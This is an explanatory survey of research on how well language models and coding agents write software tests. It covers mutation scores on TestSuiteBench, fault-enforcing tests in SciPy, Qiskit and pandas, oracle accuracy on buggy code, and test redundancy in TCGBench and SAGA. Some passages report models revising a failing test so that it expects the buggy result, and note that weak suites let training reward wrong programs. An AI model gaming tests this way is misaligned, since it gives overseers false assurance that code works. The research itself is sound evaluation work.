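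The top four agents wrote mostly valid tests, but even the best suites missed almost half of the mutants. A high share of valid tests can therefore give a developer false confidence.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. However, the mutation score and the share of reference tests passed are on different scales. A typical mutant passes more than 99% of the reference tests because it breaks only one requirement. A program that passes 92% of a typical suite of 679 tests fails about 54 of them. The agents' programs therefore tend to have more or larger faults than the mutants, and a suite that misses many mutants might still detect those faults. Egashira and colleagues did not run the agents' tests on the agents' programs, so the results don't measure how well an agent could check its own work.

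### Why the suites miss faults

Egashira and colleagues checked whether unclear specifications had led agents to avoid tests they were unsure about. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the original program to run alongside the specification, so that it could find the right output for any input. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score hardly changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. For this model, at least, uncertainty about expected results was not the main problem. It still did not try the inputs that would have exposed the faults.

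Suite size explains more of the difference in scores. Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, while Opus wrote only 9% fewer and killed many more mutants. Scores also tended to be higher on programs where an agent wrote more tests. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Opus missed 44.5% of the mutants even though it wrote nearly as many tests as the reference suites contain.

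Mutation scores tended to be lower on longer specifications. The correlation between the number of sections and the mutation score was −0.42 for Sol but only −0.16 for Opus. More reasoning raised Sol's score from 31.3% on the lowest setting to 46.5% on a very high one, but it also raised the cost per suite from $0.45 to $2.40. GPT-6 Astra on its default setting scored higher than Sol did on that very high setting and cost slightly less.

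Some agents tried out their tests without being told to. Opus wrote a trial version of the program for 149 of the 165 specifications and made its own mutants for 33. This might have helped Opus, but agents that did more of this did not always score higher. Sol wrote only four trial programs and no mutants, yet it scored higher than DeepSeek, which wrote 58. Mutation feedback improved tests for single functions, but nobody has yet run a controlled comparison of it on TestSuiteBench.

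One mutant that Sol's tests miss is in ast-grep, a tool that searches source code for a pattern. According to its specification, the `run` command accepts several files, but the mutant searches the first file and ignores the second. Sol's tests run the command with a single file, and the mutant handles that case correctly. Opus wrote a test that searches two files and expects matches from both, which kills the mutant.

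Sol's tests therefore ran the right command, but with too simple an input. Opus made a similar mistake on another ast-grep mutant, which fails to find JavaScript expressions containing `await` only when the user names no file and the tool searches the current folder. Opus tested `await` in Python and a different pattern in JavaScript, and named a file both times. To kill the mutant, a single test would have to search JavaScript for `await` without naming a file.

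Such combinations multiply quickly. A program with ten on/off options has 45 pairs of options, so a suite with one test per option can miss most of their interactions. This suggests why a prompt that asks for at least one test per behavior may not be enough.

Weak assertions caused other misses. One mutant produces a script for the Zsh shell when the user requests one for the Elvish shell. Opus's test requests an Elvish script but checks only that the result is long and mentions certain commands, so the Zsh script also passes.

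These results all come from unusually detailed specifications. For 30 programs with extensive official documentation, Egashira and colleagues gave Sol that documentation instead. Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. It also wrote 40% fewer tests, and a smaller share of them were valid. Part of the fall was unavoidable, because the mutants break requirements from the detailed specification, and an agent can hardly test a requirement that the documentation leaves out. But most projects have documentation more like the official kind, so agents would probably miss more of these faults in ordinary use.

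### Overlap between models

If different models missed different faults, a team could combine their tests. Egashira and colleagues compared the suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini on all 12,130 mutants:

| Killed by | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three suites | 3,080 | 25% |
| Opus's suite | 6,584 | 54% |
| At least one of the three | 7,134 | 59% |
| None of the three | 4,996 | 41% |

Adding Sol's and Gemini's suites to Opus's raised the total number of mutants killed by only 550. Sol's and Gemini's suites each killed more than 200 mutants that no other suite in the comparison did, but Opus's suite also killed most of the mutants they killed.

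If the three suites had missed mutants independently, together they would have killed more than 80% of them. They killed 59%, so the models tend to miss the same ones. Shared habits, such as testing one input at a time, could explain this. Some faults could also be hard for any tester to find, such as those that appear only under a rare combination of options. The comparison cannot separate these explanations. In either case, passing a second model's tests is much weaker evidence that a program is correct than it would be if the models made independent mistakes. Redundancy is thus a problem between models as well as within one suite, and later work on contest problems gives a precise formula for it.

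### Limits of the benchmark

The mutation scores probably understate how many everyday bugs these suites would catch. A bug that crashes a command on every input would make many tests fail, but the procedure for choosing mutants favors faults that make only one fail. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that their mutants need not resemble the mix of faults in real software. The procedure may also favor behavior that the reference suite checks only once over central behavior that it checks repeatedly. The reference suites may contain a good deal of repetition, because after an audit of ProgramBench, the company Vetto added steps to remove duplicate tests in its revised version, *ProgramBench Vetted*.

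The reference suites' perfect score also results from the method, because Egashira and colleagues designed each mutant to fail a particular reference test and discarded any that did not. If they had started from Opus's tests, the reference suites might have missed some of the mutants. A score of 55.5% therefore does not mean that Opus's tests are about half as good as the reference tests. The scores are more useful for comparing agents, since all of them face the same mutants. Sol also wrote the specifications and mutants, which might have given it an advantage, but its score of 37.7% shows no obvious sign of one.

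Bugs in the original programs could also become expected results in the reference tests, and then requirements in the TestSuiteBench specifications. Yang and colleagues deliberately treated each program as its own complete specification, because they found it too subjective to separate intended behavior from accidents. If an agent recognized one of these bugs and wrote a test for the sensible behavior, that test would count as invalid.

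Egashira and colleagues found 20 specifications whose expected output included the exact source line where an error occurred. Any change to the code could move that line, so a single test could have killed every mutant of the program. They removed these details by hand but expect that subtler accidental details remain.

The benchmark also has no suites that people wrote from the same specifications. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison between people and agents, based on 204,673 test files from open-source projects. The agents' files used a wider variety of unusual inputs, such as null, zero and empty lists (a score of 0.62 against 0.32 for people). People's files had a slightly higher share of strong assertions (88.1% against 85.4%). These figures come from an analysis of the test code, without mutants or known bugs, so they don't show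 which group's tests catch more faults. A file can also contain many unusual values without testing the combinations that the agents missed in TestSuiteBench.

### Tests that agents write while fixing bugs

Agents also write tests for their own use while they work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies this in 5,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent edits the project's code to resolve an issue, and the fix is then checked with the benchmark's own tests. The agent's tests don't directly affect the result, but they could help it find a mistake before it submits the fix.

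Chen and colleagues began with 3,000 existing runs, in which six models received a short suggestion to test edge cases. Some models followed it far more often than others. GPT-5.2 created a new test file for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 created one for 83.6% and solved 74.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created one for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tests.

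For the remaining 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the instructions, asking two models to write at least one new test file per issue and telling two others to write none. The table compares each model with its earlier runs on the same 500 issues. The range is the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of issues solved, in percentage points.

| Model | New instruction | Switched as asked | Solved before | Solved after | Range for the change |
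|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write test files | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write test files | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. Gemini's share of switches is low partly because it already wrote test files for 62% of the issues. Without new test files, Kimi processed 49% less input text and DeepSeek 33% less, which are larger changes than those in the results.

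This is fair evidence that the files these models wrote were not essential to most of their successful repairs, but the files may still have helped. Both models that stopped writing them solved slightly fewer issues, and the ranges allow for a loss of about six percentage points. GPT-5.2's total did not change, but it solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Some of these changes would happen in any second attempt.

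Some of the earlier runs also used a different version of the software that connects the model to the project, so the prompts were not the only difference between the runs. Each model made one attempt per issue under each instruction. The models that wrote no new files could still run the project's existing tests or try out short pieces of code, so the experiment did not compare testing with no testing.

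Most of the files were also not much like the suites in TestSuiteBench. Across the five models that wrote enough of them to analyze, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that printed a value for the agent to inspect, and only 8,796 assertions. An agent can learn from a printed value, but it has to notice for itself that the value is wrong. The study varied whether the models created such files, not how good their tests were, so it doesn't show whether a suite that caught more faults would lead to more correct repairs.

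SWE-bench Verified may also be poorly suited to detecting such an improvement. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of them. On such a problem, the benchmark could reject a correct repair that an agent reached by using a good test.

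## Tests that lock in existing bugs

The agents in TestSuiteBench worked from a specification and could not read the program. Most tools that add tests to an existing project instead give a model the code and prompt it to write tests that pass on that code. If the code has a bug, the model may write a fault-enforcing test, like the one in the delivery example that expects a charge of 5 on an order of exactly 50.

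In October 2026, Charoosaei and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg published a study of how often a model writes tests that lock in existing bugs and what happens to those tests as the project changes.

### Planting bugs in real projects

The study uses 145 pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers propose to add to a project. They come from three large Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). Developers had already accepted all of these changes, so Charoosaei and colleagues treated the resulting code as correct and planted faults in it:

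1. A tool makes small changes to the functions that the pull request modified, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. This produced 60,780 faulty versions with one fault each.
2. The researchers run the project's own tests on each version and discard the faults that these tests detect, since a developer would have noticed them. The tests detected 59% of the faults in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and only 16% in pandas.
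3. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, compares the correct and faulty versions and has up to eight attempts to write a test that distinguishes them. If every attempt fails, the researchers drop the fault as a possible equivalent mutant.
4. The same model then plays the part of a developer's assistant. It receives the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it and a list of the differences, but not the correct version. It has to write a test that runs the changed lines and passes, and it can revise the test over six turns.
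5. The researchers run the final test on both the faulty code and the correct code.

This left 16,416 tests, one for each remaining fault. The two results for each test determine its class:

| Class | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
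| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. The exact shares are uncertain because pull requests varied widely. For SciPy, the 95% confidence interval for the fault-enforcing share runs from 8.4% to 26.2%. But in all three projects, the interval for fault-enforcing tests lies entirely above the one for fault-revealing tests. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

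These percentages apply only to code with a bug that the project's tests have missed. In an ordinary project, a model would write many of its tests from correct code, so a smaller share of them would be fault-enforcing.

One fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings caused an error. The model wrote a test that expects this error. A programmer would probably find it odd that a function fails on its own defaults, but the model had to produce a passing test, and this one passed. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing tests. Tests that expect errors may therefore be a good place for a reviewer to start, but fault-enforcing tests still outnumbered fault-revealing ones by at least 2.6 to 1 among the remaining tests.

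### The filter that keeps only passing tests

Test generators usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code. This is a sensible way to remove tests with wrong expected results if the code is correct. But if the code has a bug, the filter removes every test that reveals it, because those tests fail. The remaining tests are either weak, meaning they miss the bug, or fault-enforcing, meaning they expect the buggy behavior.

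Charoosaei and colleagues kept the tests that still failed after six turns, so their counts also show what the filter would have discarded:

| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests that enforce the fault | 21% | 11% | 29% |
| Failing tests that reveal the fault | 14% | 11% | 11% |

A team that investigated the failing tests instead of deleting them would find one planted bug for every seven to nine tests. The rate would be lower in practice, because some code is correct and any test that fails on it is a false alarm. Meta's project on proposed code changes had a somewhat better rate, with eight real bugs among 41 failures, but its team had already selected those failures as the most suspicious.

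Repeated revision may make the problem worse because, as in MutGen, the model can make a failed test pass by changing the expected result to match the bug. Some of the fault-enforcing tests may have started out as fault-revealing ones. Charoosaei and colleagues don't separate this effect from the model's tendency to copy the code, and they recommend that future work do so.

The filter also causes problems with bugs that people wrote by accident. In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) ran tools including Codium CoverAgent and CoverUp on real buggy code. The tools could keep tests that confirmed the buggy behavior as correct and reject tests that would have revealed the bugs.

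### What happens as the project changes

Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests to see how long the tests would last. At each pull request, they planted the same fault in the newer code and ran the test with and without the fault. The median follow-up was four to nine months, depending on the project.

| By the last pull request | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
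|---|---|---|---|
| The test still enforced the fault | 85.5% | 82.8% | 90.9% |
| Developers had rewritten the faulty code | 14.3% | 17.2% | 8.7% |
| One of the project's own tests had detected the fault at some point | 36.3% | 6.1% | 7.6% |

The simulation's design almost guarantees the high persistence in the first row. A test that expects a particular result keeps passing until somebody changes that result, and the researchers put the fault back at every step. Nobody in the simulation reports the bug or tries to fix it. The last row is more informative because it shows how often the developers' own work would have exposed the bug, which was rare in Qiskit and pandas.

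Charoosaei and colleagues also simulated a project that keeps accepting faulty changes. Each of the 246 simulations started from one pull request and moved through the later ones, adding another fault and the test that enforces it wherever a suitable pair was available. The simulated projects ended with an average of 10 to 13 faults and a maximum of 24. At the end, working tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults.

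In 44,974 checks, other faults made a test stop accepting its own fault only 55 times, so a team cannot count on one bug to expose the bad test for another. The projects' own tests detected at least 14% to 30% of the faults. Charoosaei and colleagues describe the simulation as a "deliberately adverse stress test", not a model of how real bugs accumulate, and it does not measure how many bad tests a real project contains.

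### How realistic the experiment is

The planted faults are simpler than many real bugs. Charoosaei and colleagues found that many of the fault-revealing tests involved obvious and unrealistic faults, so they think models would reveal fewer real bugs than their figures suggest.

Real bugs might also be easier for a model to copy than planted ones. Some come from a programmer's misunderstanding, which can appear in the function's name, comments and documentation as well as its code. A planted bug changes only the code, so the surrounding text may still hint at the right behavior. The study included no real bugs, so it could not test this.

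The simulation assumes that a developer accepts the generated tests without checking them. Charoosaei and colleagues say this is common in "vibe coding", in which people trust whatever the model produces. But some teams do check, and Meta's engineers rejected about a quarter of the tests they reviewed from ACH. Review helps only if the reviewer compares the expected result with what the program is supposed to do, because a fault-enforcing test passes when it is run.

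All the tests came from one small model. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that stronger models might write even more fault-enforcing tests because they better follow the instruction to produce a passing test. But stronger models might also recognize more of the bugs, and the study cannot show which effect would be larger.

### Whether models follow the code or its purpose

An earlier paper, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested more directly how buggy code affects a model's judgment. It gave models Java code and a test, and asked whether the test's assertion was correct. In the comparison below, the assertion is always correct, but the code is either correct or has a planted bug. The figures are the shares of assertions the models accepted when shown the whole class and its documentation.

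| Model | With correct code | With buggy code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% |

Every model rejected more correct assertions when the code was buggy. One model's explanation for rejecting an assertion was that the method was "expected" to return −2, a value taken from the buggy code. GPT-5-mini, the newest model, judged assertions most accurately when the code was correct, but its accuracy dropped the most when the code was buggy. This may be because a model that reads code more accurately is also more likely to notice that a correct assertion conflicts with buggy code, and then reject the assertion.

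The researchers also warned GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain a bug, but the model still based most of its judgments on the code. Descriptive names helped more than the warning. When the researchers replaced the names of developers' tests and variables with labels such as "test0" and "var1", accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. A name such as "shouldThrowForExistingPath" indicates what the programmer wanted, even if the code does something else.

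Judging an assertion is not the same as writing a test, which is what Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied. Five models wrote programs for short Python exercises, and the researchers kept programs that gave wrong answers. They excluded bugs that most of the exercise's tests exposed, and chose the hardest remaining bug for each exercise. These bugs were therefore genuine mistakes by models. The researchers then asked the same model for tests in one of two ways:

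- In the same conversation, after the model had written the faulty program, the tests detected about 14% of the bugs.
- In a new conversation with only the description of the exercise, they detected 25%.

A test counted as detecting a bug only if it revealed the fault. All five models did better with the description alone. Longer reasoning, a summary of the code or a round of self-checking did not eliminate the difference.

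Tests written from the description detected more bugs, even though their inputs were often less likely to expose the faulty behavior. This suggests that their advantage was in the expected results. A model that sees the faulty program can pick an input that triggers the bug and then write down the wrong answer. Neither coverage, which was above 95% in almost every setting, nor the number of tests explained the difference.

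Even so, the tests written from the description missed three quarters of the bugs. This may be partly because each model was testing for its own mistakes. If it misread the exercise when it wrote the program, it could misread it again when it wrote the tests.

It is less clear how much a description helps once the model has seen faulty code. In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, it added only 1.9 percentage points. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, found a much larger benefit with 11 older models. These are the average shares of bugs detected in their three sets of exercises:

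| What the model saw | Bugs detected |
|---|---|
| Description only | 69% |
| Description and faulty code | 63% |
| Faulty code only | 42% |

The two studies used different models, and Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose harder bugs, so it is hard to say why their results differ. In both studies, a description without the faulty code gave the best result of these three options.

Another experiment seems at first to contradict the idea that models copy the code. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) had eight models write tests for 22,374 variants of short Java and Python programs from a public collection. In some variants, a one-line edit changed what the program did. The models saw only the edited program, without a description, and had to write tests that pass on it.

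Of the 119,163 tests for these altered programs, 23,977 failed. Almost all the failed tests (23,737) ran the changed code and passed on the original program, which the model had not seen in that session. For example, one program counts the distinct strings in a list, and its altered version ignores the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and gave 10 as the expected answer, although the altered program it was given returns 9.

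Haroon and colleagues treat the altered behavior as intended, so they count these tests as mistakes. If the change were a bug, the same tests would reveal it. These tests make up about 20% of the total, far more than the 2.4% to 4.8% in the Luxembourg study.

Familiarity could explain much of this difference. Haroon and colleagues think the models remembered similar programs from their training data. The models might also have worked out a short program's purpose from its structure, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Neither memory nor structure would help as much with an unusual function deep inside Qiskit. The procedures also differed. Haroon and colleagues let the models repair a test only if it did not compile, whereas the model in the Luxembourg study could keep revising a test until it passed.

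Haroon and colleagues did not run the passing tests on the original programs, so it is unknown how many of those tests enforced the altered behavior. The results as a whole suggest that models base tests on both the code and its inferred purpose. Buggy code has more influence when the purpose is hard to infer or when the tool requires tests to pass.

### Writing expected results from requirements

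One possible remedy is to hide the code and have the model work out the expected results from a statement of what the program should do. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (July 2026) tested this with five models on ten real bugs from Defects4J. Each model read a requirement and wrote a small program to compute the right answer for any input. The researchers compared the program's answers with those of an oracle they had written themselves and with the actual software's output.

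| Model | Agreement with the researchers' oracle | Agreement with the software |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 86% |
| Llama-3 | 87% | 85% |
| Qwen-3 | 84% | 81% |
| Gemma-3n | 71% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 64% |

Four of the five models agreed slightly more closely with the requirement, but this is weak evidence that they can avoid reproducing a bug, because they were not given the software's code and could not have copied a bug from it. The experiment is more useful as a measure of how well a model can turn a requirement into expected results.

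By that measure, even the best model was wrong on about one input in nine. A suite built from its answers would contain many tests that fail on correct code. Results also varied by bug. Every model got a time-zone rule right, but all struggled with a rule that selects a number format by counting digits. With only ten bugs, one or two difficult rules can change a model's average considerably.

The study, which the researchers call a pilot, probably makes the method look better than it would be in ordinary use. The models got help from requirements based on the fixes, and they may also have seen the bugs in training. Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, warn that Defects4J is probably in the training data of language models.

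A larger study of writing tests from text, *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (2022), describes LIBRO, a system that reads a bug report and writes a test to reproduce the bug. It reproduced 251 Defects4J bugs (33.5%) and 32.2% of the bugs in a newer collection. The similar rates suggest that memorized bugs did not account for most of its success. But a bug report already describes what is wrong, so LIBRO's task is easier than finding a bug that nobody has noticed.

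The code can still help with choosing inputs. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) takes a generated test that makes the faulty program and the reference solution behave differently, and keeps only its inputs. A model then writes the expected result from the description, without seeing the faulty program. A project with an unknown bug has no reference solution for selecting inputs this way, but its developers could still hide the code from the model when it writes the expected results.

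*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research in this area, also notes that everyday software rarely has a written specification from which to derive those results. In TestSuiteBench, one agent's tests killed far fewer mutants when it had only ordinary documentation. But short descriptions can be enough for simple functions. When Konstantinou and colleagues made the descriptions of some exercises vaguer, tests written from them still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more bugs than tests written with the faulty code in view.

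A requirement can also allow more than one correct result. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of sorting records when some have the same key. If the requirement does not specify which of these should come first, a test that requires one order will reject correct programs. A better test checks that the keys are in order, that no record is missing and that the original list has not changed.

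### When a record of current behavior is useful

Tests that copy the code's behavior are valuable when the code is right. They can be written without a specification, and they fail when a developer changes that behavior by accident. Huang and colleagues conclude that generated tests are better suited to protecting mature code than to checking new code, where they are more likely to "bake in" errors.

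There is good evidence that this protection works. AdverTest wrote tests from repaired Java programs, and these detected two thirds of the real bugs in the earlier versions. Many of the weak tests in the Luxembourg study could be useful in the same way. These tests are correct but miss one particular planted fault, so they might still catch a different mistake later.

A fault-enforcing test is still partly useful as a regression test, because it fails when the behavior changes. But people may take the test as proof that the old behavior was intended. A developer who has just fixed a known bug may quickly see that the test is wrong, but someone who changes the same code for another reason and doesn't know about the bug might restore the faulty behavior to make the test pass.

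Charoosaei and colleagues recommend that reviewers check the expected values in generated tests against the specification or the pull request description before accepting the tests. They also suggest that tools report a failing test as a possible bug in the code, instead of repairing or deleting the test automatically.

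## Redundant tests and the limit on detection: TCGBench

A computer can produce thousands of valid tests for one problem if a trusted reference solution supplies the expected results. This avoids most fault-enforcing tests, but a long suite can still be weak if its tests keep catching the same wrong programs. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies how far redundancy limits such suites.

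TCGBench, introduced in July 2025, is a set of 1,840 recent problems from the programming-contest sites AtCoder, Codeforces and Nowcoder. Each problem comes with an average of about 37 contestants' programs that either gave a wrong answer or took too long.

### Detection rate and verifier accuracy

Ma and colleagues use two main measures. The detection rate is the share of wrong programs that fail at least one test, which equals the true negative rate. Verifier accuracy is the share of problems for which the test suite catches every known wrong program.

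If two problems have ten wrong programs each and the test suites miss two of the 20, the detection rate is 90%. Verifier accuracy is 50% if both missed programs belong to the same problem, but 0% if each problem has one missed program.

Verifier accuracy matters in training because a model makes many attempts at each problem, and if the tests miss one kind of wrong program, the model can be rewarded for it repeatedly. But the measure depends on how many wrong programs the researchers have collected, since adding more can lower it but never raise it. Neither measure counts correct programs that a suite rejects.

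### Three ways to write the tests

Ma and colleagues first had DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen2.5 models write 50 tests per problem, each with an input and an expected output. Only a small share of the tests matched the reference solution. The valid ones often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs, and verifier accuracy was around 10%.

Random inputs worked better. A model supplied them, and the reference solution computed the outputs. On the AtCoder problems, 100 such tests caught 82.9% of the wrong programs, and verifier accuracy was 21.9%.

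Their own method, SAGA, also uses the reference solution for the outputs, but chooses the inputs with the help of programs that people wrote:

1. A model receives the problem and ten correct programs. It looks for the limits and special cases that these programs handle.
2. It also compares a contestant's correct program with the same person's last wrong attempt, to find inputs on which the two differ.
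3. It writes short scripts that generate inputs for these cases, and code that checks whether the inputs obey the problem's rules.
4. The reference solution computes the expected outputs.

With 50 tests per problem, SAGA caught 93.8% of the wrong AtCoder programs and reached a verifier accuracy of 41.3%. Ma and colleagues also compared several methods on 270 newer problems from all three sites, using DeepSeek-V3 and 50 tests each time:

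| Method | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain (the model writes inputs and outputs) | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| EvalPlus (makes small changes to existing inputs) | 71.1% | 15.2% |
| Random inputs | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA with correct programs only | 88.0% | 26.1% |
| SAGA with pairs of wrong and corrected programs only | 88.2% | 26.7% |
| Full SAGA | 90.6% | 32.6% |

Even the best suites missed at least one known wrong program on two thirds of the problems. The misses are concentrated in certain problems. Each problem has about 41 wrong programs, so if SAGA had an independent 9.4% chance of missing each one, it would catch all of them on fewer than 2% of the problems. It actually caught all of them on 32.6%.

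SAGA may have an advantage in this comparison, because it uses contestants' wrong programs to write tests and is then graded on wrong programs for the same problems. If the two groups overlap, some of the bugs it catches were already in its input. This can't explain the whole improvement, because the version that used only correct programs also did much better than random inputs. But the wrong programs seem to help. When Ma and colleagues removed them and doubled the number of correct programs, verifier accuracy on the Codeforces problems fell from 47.1% to 38.7%.

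The method also needs human attempts at the same problem. Contest sites have plenty of these, but a company writing a new program does not.

Weak suites can inflate a model's results. LiveCodeBench, a widely used coding benchmark, uses random test inputs. Ma and colleagues collected model-written programs that had passed its tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a practice site with its own private tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

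### Why more tests stop helping

Ma and colleagues explain the limit with a formula that has three quantities: the number of tests, n; the average chance that one test catches a wrong program, p; and the average correlation between tests, r. The correlation is 0 if the tests catch wrong programs independently and 1 if they always catch the same ones.

If the tests were independent, a wrong program would pass all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. When the tests are correlated, the formula replaces n with a smaller, effective number of tests:

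```
effective number = n / (1 + (n - 1) r)
detection rate   = about 1 - (1 - p)^(effective number)
ceiling          = about 1 - (1 - p)^(1 / r)
```

The concept of an effective number comes from survey research, where interviewing ten members of one family gives a researcher less information than interviewing ten strangers. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, which limits detection.

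For example, let each test catch 10% of the wrong programs (p = 0.10), with an average correlation of 0.05. Then 100 tests count as about 17 independent ones:

| Number of tests | Effective number | Detection rate | Detection rate if tests were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 52% | 65% |
| 20 | 10.3 | 66% | 88% |
| 50 | 14.5 | 78% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 87% | almost 100% |
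| No limit | 20 | 88% | 100% |

Going from 100 tests to 1,000 raises the detection rate by only about four percentage points. Better tests help much more. With 100 tests, halving the correlation to 0.025 raises the rate from 83% to 95%, and doubling p to 0.20 instead raises it to 98%.

These figures are approximate. The formula uses a single average strength and a single average correlation for all the tests, and assumes that both stay the same as the suite grows. It also treats correlated tests as a smaller number of independent ones. Ma and colleagues choose that number to match the variance in the number of failed tests, but this does not determine how often a wrong program passes every test.

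Two imaginary sets of wrong programs show how much this can matter. Both have p = 0.10 and r = 0.05, so the formula gives both a ceiling of 88%:

- In one set, 31% of the programs pass every test that the generator could ever produce, and each test has a 14.5% chance of catching any of the others. The true ceiling is 69%.
- In the other set, each test has a 3.3% chance of catching any program in one half and a 16.7% chance of catching any program in the other half. Here 100 tests catch about 98% of the programs, and enough tests would catch them all.

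The true limit therefore depends on how many wrong programs the generator's inputs never expose, or expose too rarely to matter in practice. The function that makes delivery free only above 50 is wrong for a single order total, 50 itself. A generator that picks whole-number totals at random from 0 to a million has about a one-in-a-million chance of picking 50 on each test. A few hundred more random totals would hardly help, but one deliberate test at 50 would catch the bug.

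In Ma and colleagues' experiments with random inputs, the detection rate leveled off below 100%, as the formula predicts. This supports the general pattern of diminishing returns, but the experiments used a limited number of tests, so they cannot show that the rate would never reach 100%.

Other experiments have found the same pattern. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, used 500 Codeforces problems and 100,000 wrong programs by contestants. The table gives the share of these programs that different numbers of tests caught:

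| Who wrote the tests | 1 test | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 67.5% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 82.3% | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| Two human experts | 56.2% | 85.7% | 93.5% | 97.2% |

Five of GPT-4.1's tests together caught 67.5% of the wrong programs. Five independent tests, each with the detection rate of a single GPT-4.1 test, would catch 95%, so GPT-4.1's tests overlap in what they catch. The experts' tests overlap too, since five of them caught 85.7% and five independent tests with the same individual detection rate would catch 98%. The experts worked on only 20 of the problems, so their figures are less certain.

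A pilot study in *MIST-RL* (2026) measured the repetition directly. CodeRM-8B, a small model trained to write tests, wrote 20 tests for each of a set of short Python exercises. The best quarter of the tests, usually the first five, accounted for more than 85% of the suite's mutation score. About 60% of the later assertions checked parts of the program where earlier tests had already killed every mutant.

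Additional tests become redundant sooner for simple functions than for complex ones, so a fixed number of tests can be too many for one function and far too few for another. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025), strong models covered nearly 95% of the lines of simple functions with eight to ten tests, and further tests added little. On complex functions, coverage was still rising after 20 tests but remained below 60%.

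### Counting distinct failure patterns

A correlation summarizes redundancy in one number but doesn't identify which tests are redundant. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, proposed a more detailed method in October 2025. They make a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test, and write 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. Here is such a table, or binary matrix, for the delivery function:

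| Wrong program | Order of 60 | Order of 70 | Order of 20 | Order of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free only above 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Free from 51 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always charges 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Returns 6 in place of 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The top two rows are identical, so these programs count as one failure pattern. The columns for 60 and 70 are also identical, so one of those tests is redundant. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of independent rows, where no row can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of the others. Counting independent columns always gives the same number. The rank here is 3.

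The rank is also an upper limit on how many of these tests a suite needs. Three independent columns, such as those for 60, 20 and 50, are enough to catch every program in the table and to tell the three patterns apart. A reward only requires catching the programs, which can take fewer tests. Here, the tests at 20 and 50 catch all four.

Luo and colleagues used this idea to build TC-Bench, a benchmark for methods of writing tests. For each contest problem, they kept as many wrong programs as the rank, choosing ones whose failures overlapped as little as possible. They also removed programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests, because almost any suite would catch them. This left 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the original submissions.

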